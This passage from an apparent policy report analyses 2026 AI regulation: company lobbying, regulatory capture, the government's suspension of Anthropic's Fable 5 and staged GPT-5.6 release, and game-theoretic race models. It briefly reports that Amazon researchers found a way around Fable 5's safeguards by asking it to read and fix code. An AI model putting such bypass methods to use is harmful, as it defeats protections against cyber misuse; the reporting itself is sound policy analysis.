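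Anthropic has moved steadily towards supporting stricter rules. In 2024 it objected to penalizing careless developers before their models had caused harm. In 2025 it campaigned for transparency laws, and by June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block a model in advance. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have imposed costs while missing the real dangers. Mythos's hacking ability then made one danger concrete. Anthropic also became less willing to let federal law override state law. In June it could accept preemption by a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, but in November Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

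Amodei's explanation is plausible, and the evidence about cyber risk did change. But Anthropic's commercial position changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to go public. Both changes happened in the same months, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

### The dispute over open-weight models

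Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, because their developers can't update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Supporters of these models like that no company can control who uses them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify them freely.

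On July 24, Nvidia's Huang argued that open models give cyber defenders more tools, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models. Four days later, Zuckerberg argued that wide access to AI protects against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to be on both sides of the debate. OpenAI signed the letter, but it has also joined Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open-weight models.

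Each company's argument suits its business. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, which free alternatives undercut. Nvidia sells chips, so more developers and users mean more customers. This doesn't make either argument wrong. A useful test is how a particular rule would affect a careful open-weight developer.

A rule can burden open-weight developers even if it never mentions open weights. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse the release of an unsafe model. A company that serves a closed model can comply by switching it off, but an open-weight developer cannot, so the government would have to be much surer that an open-weight model is safe before release. Incident reporting would have the opposite effect. Khan notes that it depends on a developer being able to observe how people use its model, so OpenAI's version would in practice exempt open-weight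 models. Testing every model of a given capability before release, as Hassabis suggests, treats open-weight and closed models most equally, though an open-weight developer would still find it harder to remedy a failed test later.

### What happened to the drafts

A change that follows lobbying may have other causes. The evidence that lobbying caused it is stronger if a company had asked for that particular change, and stronger still if the person who made the change says they did so because of the lobbying.

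California's SB 1047 meets both conditions. Early versions would have created a state agency for frontier models, made some false safety statements punishable as perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators removed the agency and focused enforcement on companies that had caused a catastrophe. In August, legislators removed the agency and the perjury provision and limited the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

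Governor Newsom's veto the next month is harder to attribute to lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The industry also made this argument, and Newsom could have learned it from lobbyists or reached it independently.

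SB 53 grew out of recommendations by experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto. A July 2025 version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. Industry groups had opposed the bill, though it isn't clear whose objections led to the audits being dropped. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined the European Code of Practice or signed a federal testing agreement. The final law includes a narrower provision than OpenAI requested. It lets the state's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. OpenAI may have influenced that provision.

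Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though this is the company's own assessment. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote, when the bill already had strong support. The endorsement's more important effect may have been to weaken the claim that no frontier developer could operate under such a law.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Hochul during the six months before she signed it, and the amendments she negotiated removed the ban and most of the penalties. Hochul wanted clearer duties and consistency with California, which are reasonable aims regardless of lobbying. But lobbying in California may also have indirectly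 affected New York's law, because once California had settled for disclosure, companies could ask New York for the same terms in the name of consistency.

The first of three public drafts of the European Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. The final Code names only weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks that every signatory must assess. It treats the ability to automate AI research as something to consider when looking for risks. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the Code, while other participants had much less access. The workshops gave developers an opportunity to influence the text, but their existence doesn't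 show which edits resulted. Meta still found the final text unacceptable, so not every developer got what it wanted.

Much of the industry lobbied Congress to preempt state AI laws, and failed. The House voted in May 2025 to block such laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed it, but so had many governors, state attorneys general and children's advocates, and the margin was too large to depend on one company. In December, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to a defence bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

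Newer proposals would combine preemption with federal safety duties. Khan warns that Congress could pass preemption quickly, while the tests and standards meant to replace state law would take years to develop. Until then, neither state law nor the federal standards would protect the public. Congress could prevent this by letting state laws lapse only once CAISI can carry out the evaluations.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan in an essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The essay can't have caused the proposal, which already existed. But Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, so he may have influenced the proposal before the essay appeared, and the administration may have influenced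 his plan. The accord that Trump and the six executives signed in September didn't create a FINRA-style body.

Lobbying is easier to link to bills that were narrowed or failed than to laws that passed. The federal legislative process favors a bill's opponents, since a bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature. A network that wants no new rules needs to win at only one of these stages, so Leading the Future can get much of what it wants even if few members of Congress agree with it.

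### How capture works

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter. Later researchers asked for more proof before using the word "capture". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define it as regulation that the industry intentionally and repeatedly directs away from the public interest. By that definition, a rule that benefits large companies isn't captured if it also serves the public better than the alternatives.

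For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems officials consider and which solutions seem realistic. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information that policymakers need. Seven mentioned the high status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media. These counts don't measure how much each kind of influence changes policy.

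The 2026 proposals contain examples of several channels. OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House order on AI and the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint defines safety as protection from catastrophes, which leaves out discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan considers this definition the blueprint's most consequential choice. Catastrophic risk deserves its own law, but legislators who adopt the definition without noticing it may think they have dealt with all of AI safety.

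Developers' control of information could last longer than any bill. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers to decide how to measure recursive self-improvement, using data that developers supply. That measure would determine which models count as dangerous, so even a strict law could do little if the companies had chosen an undemanding test. The blueprint would also bring industry researchers into CAISI on temporary appointments, but Khan notes that it doesn't mention recusal rules or waiting periods before they return to industry.

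### Does the capture charge fit the proposals?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, he compared the plans of Amodei and Hassabis to a "DMV for AI" in August 2026. He argued that models would wait in line for tests, as American drivers do for licences at the DMV, and that the rules would end up protecting the largest companies.

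These objections partly conflict. A long queue would hurt large developers most, because they release the most models. Delay could still favour them if they had enough money to wait and a smaller competitor didn't. But an incumbent trying to protect its position would normally prefer a rule that was expensive to meet the first time and quick to meet afterwards.

Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups are far below both financial thresholds. Among the companies covered, the smallest would bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would use 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.1% at one earning $20 billion. Fees that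 rise with revenue would reduce that difference.

The other plans offer small companies less protection. OpenAI says it wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but its blueprint does not define the threshold. Khan compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. Hassabis would cover every model that reached frontier level on regularly updated benchmarks, so a small company that trained an unusually good model would face the same tests as Google. That makes sense for safety, because a model's danger does not depend on the size of its developer, but someone else should then pay for a small company's tests.

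The experts in the 2024 interviews worried mainly that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, which is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. OpenAI's blueprint is more open to that criticism than Anthropic's because it would replace state laws that already apply with a test that can't stop a release. The criticism applies even more strongly to Leading the Future's campaign, since its backers have spent tens of millions of dollars to keep regulation light.

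Axios reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Nadella praised Hassabis's plan, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". This agreement between rivals makes it less likely that one company designed the rules to hurt another. But large companies can share an interest in keeping newcomers out, so Sacks's theory would also predict their agreement. Meta and Nvidia fit the theory less well, because both could easily afford to comply but have campaigned for openness instead of licensing.

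Support from people who wouldn't profit is better evidence. Researchers such as Hinton, who have no frontier company to protect, also want binding limits. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the July petition for tools to slow development, although many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Some of Anthropic's requests would also hurt Anthropic. A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one would affect the leading developer first. Competitors would face the same wait when they reached that level, so the leader might keep its position, but it would lose some of the speed that investors are funding.

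The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest against particular provisions, such as early preemption, undefined thresholds and standards that companies help to write. Legislators can change all of these and still require testing. Khan suggests that government evaluators could do the testing, since the United States has only about five frontier developers and may not need a new industry of private auditors. If the companies that asked for regulation then opposed a version with government evaluators and independently written tests, Sacks would have much better evidence of capture than any available now.

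## What happened to competition when Washington held models back?

In June 2026, while companies and legislators were still arguing over whether the government should be able to block a model, the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. This episode is the best available evidence of how holding back American models affects competition, though there is little public data on it.

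| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump ordered agencies to design a review of models with advanced hacking abilities | Executive order that names no statute |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone | Export-control law |
| June 26 | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | White House request |
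| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | Commerce lifted its controls after private talks |
| July 8 | Axios reported a "green light" for a broad release of GPT-5.6 | None claimed |
| August 4 | Officials described the finished review framework to selected companies | The June order |

### The order of June 2

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials.

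An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

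The 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay restricted to those partners. A developer and the government could agree to keep it restricted indefinitely.

The order has no statute behind it, so it cannot compel a developer to take part. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Commerce therefore probably did not contradict the order's text when it turned to export controls ten days later, although it did contradict the order's message.

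### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, though its older models stayed available.

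Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account of what followed with the government's, which Sacks gave. Sacks said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as a last resort.

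In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said that the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

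The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic on the technical point in an open letter. If they were right, attackers could use another model, so the order did little to stop them, and it also sent paying customers to look for alternatives. Some critics suspected a vendetta, because officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities and the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make that suspicion less convincing.

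Mythos 5 returned for a limited group in late June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The Atlantic Council notes that many export restrictions come with a public explanation in the Federal Register, but Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately. Another developer in the same position would not know what commitments it would need to make.

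### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without consulting the public first, and had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

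Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

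The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as an export, but an ordinary customer receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has written that potential access to a technology is not a release.

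The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, as American developers accuse Chinese ones of doing. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak because the rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to a narrower argument, that particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This narrower argument would not easily justify cutting off every foreign user.

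In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The Trump administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, but the same legal question will arise if the department sends another developer a similar letter.

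### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI received a request, not an order, from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve customers one by one or limit the launch to about 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

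*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default but wrote that complying was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

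The restricted period lasted about two weeks, which OpenAI used for more testing by outside experts. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for weeks and OpenAI had given officials a month of previews, but neither secured an unrestricted launch. OpenAI's briefings may have helped it get a request instead of a legal order, though it also had Anthropic's experience to learn from.

### The unpublished framework

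*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials briefed a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the text would stay private. The officials also planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

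Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. Neither term had a clear definition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

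During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees reportedly have limited access to it. Limiting their access could affect competition more than a late launch would. AI writes most of the code at leading developers, so a company that could not use its newest model for 30 days would probably build the next one more slowly. A competitor that declined the review could keep using its newest model. If the limits on employees are strict, each company has a reason to stay out of the framework unless its rivals join too.

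The framework's text has remained secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on September 10. A month later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question already mattered to Britain, whose institute had just lost access to some American models.

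The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November the national cyber director's office still refused to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Super Intelligence Force, whose 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, could recommend publishing the framework or replacing it.

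### Voluntary review or licensing?

Critics with different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order itself as the start of an involuntary preapproval system.

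They argue that a company cannot freely refuse a request after watching officials shut down a competitor's product. The sequence of events supports this argument. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval that it had not expected and did not like. Under the reported limits on British access in September, American testing was also treated as a required first step.

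The administration responds that the order's provisions are voluntary. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the administration told reporters it had neither approved nor disapproved GPT-5.6's release. It has not invoked the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report their safety tests. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 without a permit. After GPT-5.6 was cleared for wide release, Altman called the talks "a very productive process", though he has good reason to be polite because he will need officials' goodwill for his company's next model.

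The June 12 letter imposed an actual licence requirement on two named models, so "de facto" is too weak a description of it. The phrase fits GPT-5.6 well, because officials approved individual customers without legal power to do so. Whether it fits the August framework depends on what would happen to a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway.

Many of the critics do not object to licensing itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. It objects that officials acted after the launch, based on another company's report, and without any agreed threshold. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

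Several proposals would limit the government's power to hold models back. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that a developer should be free to release its model if the review period ends without a decision. The Atlantic Council wants the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a public model, and to notify Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would end automatically after 30 days. That limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown, but the written finding might have prevented it, because Commerce would have had to put its evidence in writing for Anthropic and Congress to examine.

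### Who is inside the framework?

Only a handful of companies attended the August 4 meeting, and Semafor reports that some in the industry worry the firms left out may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Nolan reports that small and open-source laboratories also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A hospital or bank choosing a supplier might well pay for that reassurance.

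The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so their developers can release them without waiting up to 30 days. This could help a company catch up with the leaders. The exclusion also means that the review does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. The framework is too new and too secret for anyone to have measured whether open-weight developers gain more from speed than they lose in trust.

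The government's influence over which customers get access to models has received less attention. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with approved access in early August but found no published criteria for choosing them. An approved bank can look for flaws in its software with a tool that unapproved competitors lack. Just Security cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Without published criteria, companies have a reason to lobby for access as well as for favorable rules.

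The models that officials held back in the summer of 2026 belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two companies bore most of the harm, even though they had closer contact with officials than almost any small developer had. Just Security also argues that leading developers can use their partnership with the White House to protect their position, and that may happen eventually.

Amazon's role shows why published rules on evidence would help. Amazon reportedly supplied the finding that led to Fable 5's shutdown, and two weeks later its Bedrock platform was one of the ways approved customers accessed GPT-5.6. Nothing suggests that Amazon was trying to harm Anthropic, and as an investor in the company it had a lot to lose. But a company with different interests could bring officials a similar report about a competitor, and there is no public standard for how serious a flaw must be before officials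 act on it.

### What did competitors gain?

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about 14. Both periods were less than half the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". The restrictions also delayed sales rather than training. Anthropic's American employees could apparently keep working on the next model, though its foreign researchers lost access to the current ones. The restrictions therefore probably disrupted sales but did little to slow the race to build more capable models.

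The amount of business Anthropic lost is not publicly known. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them could switch to an older Claude model without leaving Anthropic, and others could use GPT-5.5. Customers also learned that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without warning, which may affect their contracts long after the model's return.

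OpenAI's prices give no sign that competition weakened while Anthropic's best model was off the market, though OpenAI may have set them before June 12. The company listed GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable version, at $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $30 per million that the model writes. The mid-sized Terra cost half as much. OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, which implies that GPT-5.5 had cost the same as Sol. So OpenAI did not raise the price of its best model, and it halved the price of performance similar to GPT-5.5's.

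Some competitors used the shutdown to advertise their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, list releases that developers marketed as free from American controls, including GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai, which came out the day after the order, and Fugu Ultra from Sakana AI of Tokyo. The shutdown did not cause the GLM-5.2 release, since Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, but it did give the company a sales argument. There are no figures on how many customers that argument persuaded.

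The rest of the evidence is mostly opinion. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and said that constant leapfrogging between developers had driven AI's progress. Their predictions are plausible for a government that delayed every release for months, but they can't be tested with two short interruptions.

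### Did the restrictions help Chinese developers?

Sacks warned in June that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The think tank CEPA went further, asserting without measurement that Chinese competitors were gaining ground as the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt cyber defenders. If American models are late, or might disappear, some customers will choose a Chinese model they can download and keep.

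Usage of Chinese models did rise around that time. Axios reported in late June that they held several top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But Axios linked the surge to customers trying to cut their AI costs. OpenRouter's rankings also leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they cannot show how many of Fable 5's users moved to a Chinese model.

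The most relevant evidence on American companies is a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20. Start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customize and worked well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). By then Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had been widely available for more than four months, so a shortage of American models cannot explain why the trend continued.

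It had also begun earlier. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. DeepSeek was then charging about $0.42 per million output tokens for its V3.2 model. Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, launched at $6, roughly 14 times as much. The two models differ in quality, but for a company that processes millions of routine customer messages, that price difference matters more than a delay of two or three weeks in a model it might not have bought anyway.

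Low prices therefore explain most of the documented adoption in the United States, though the restrictions may have added to it. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is partly protected from another restriction like the one on June 12, and a manager who values that protection might say only that open models are easier to control. If the restrictions had a large effect of their own, Chinese models should have gained most among customers who had been using Fable 5 and lost some of that gain after July 1, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

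The effect was probably stronger abroad. Commerce aimed its order at foreign nationals, who have more reason than Americans to fear losing access again, and the House report does not cover them. But Chinese models carry some of the same risk, because Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to them. The interruption also did not give Chinese developers a lasting technical advantage, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 slipped in the world rankings after July.

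Restrictions would do more harm if Chinese models could already perform the dangerous tasks. Axios cited two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model keeps it from defenders while attackers can download a similar one. The case against restrictions is weaker for a model like Mythos 5 if it is well ahead of any public model, since a delay of even a few weeks gives defenders time to repair their software.

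The House chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A good American open model would suit a start-up that chose Qwen for its price. Publishing the review framework would make little difference to that start-up, but it could matter a good deal to a European bank that lost access to Fable 5 and still doesn't know what would lead Washington to hold a model back again.

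## Can talks with governments slow the race between companies?

The restrictions of June 2026 delayed sales but probably did little to slow development. A company that slows development to work on safety gives competitors time to catch up, so each has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. Two formal models show what a government could change about this incentive, and events in 2026 show how far companies have got by themselves.

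### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

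A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The authors call e "enmity", a measure of how much a team dislikes a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants its safety level, s, to be as high as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety level more than Δ below s, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its loss when the leader wins safely instead of it. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s > Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

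With a lead of 0.2 and an aversion of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. A lead of 0.5 or more would completely remove the pressure to cut safety.

The paper's game doesn't include a regulator, but one is easy to add. The table shows what happens if a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.8.

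| Rule | Winner's safety level | Disaster risk | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Minimum of 0.8 for both | 0.8 to almost 1 | At most 20% | 0.8 to almost 1 | 0.4 to almost 0.5 |
| Minimum of 0.8 for the leader only | Just under 0.6, and the follower wins | About 40% | About 0.3 | About 0.6 |

If the legal safety minimum applies to both teams, the leader can raise its safety almost to the maximum of 1, because the follower would have to break the law to overtake. Both teams do better than they would without the rule. If the minimum applies only to the leader, it still lowers the risk, but the leader loses the race and is worse off than with no rule. A company could therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

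More information can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with an aversion of 0.5:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk when μ = 1 | Disaster risk when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
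| Only its own capability | 56% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether cutting a precaution would win it the race, so the possible gain doesn't justify the danger. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. These results are a reason to be careful about publishing how capable each company's unreleased models are. They don't apply to publishing the companies' precautions, which the paper treats separately.

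The 60% in the example comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast. In the model, the race happens once and has a single prize, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents. The model also assumes that every disaster is total, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that the teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include uncertain information, different levels of enmity and changes over time.

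### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies would choose to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level, while still competing on everything else. They identify five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate:

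- It trusts the others to cooperate too.
- It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it turns out to be the only careful company.
- It gains little from being the only careless one.
- It expects a bad outcome if everyone is careless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the careless one gets 12. Each company then gains 2 by being careless, whatever the other does, so trust alone can't solve the problem. If a government fines any careless company 3, being careless gets a company 9 instead of 10 when its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 2 when its rival is careless. Each company is then better off being careful, even if it doesn't trust its competitor at all.

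Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is harder when the leading developers are close together, because each has more to gain by not cooperating. Frontier developers are that close now. Their paper also quotes OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, and under the promise OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies.

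This model is simplified too, as the paper says. Real companies can be more or less careful, and may underinvest in safety without meaning to. They also can't always tell whether a competitor is keeping an agreement. Outside evaluators could help with this even without the power to punish anyone.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace but couldn't slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, and that developers in a joint pause would need to be able to check on one another (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said that month that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

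### Race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how one company can improve the others without an agreement. In this theory, a careful company publishes its safety techniques so that competitors can use them. Its good practices attract researchers and customers, which pushes competitors to copy those practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

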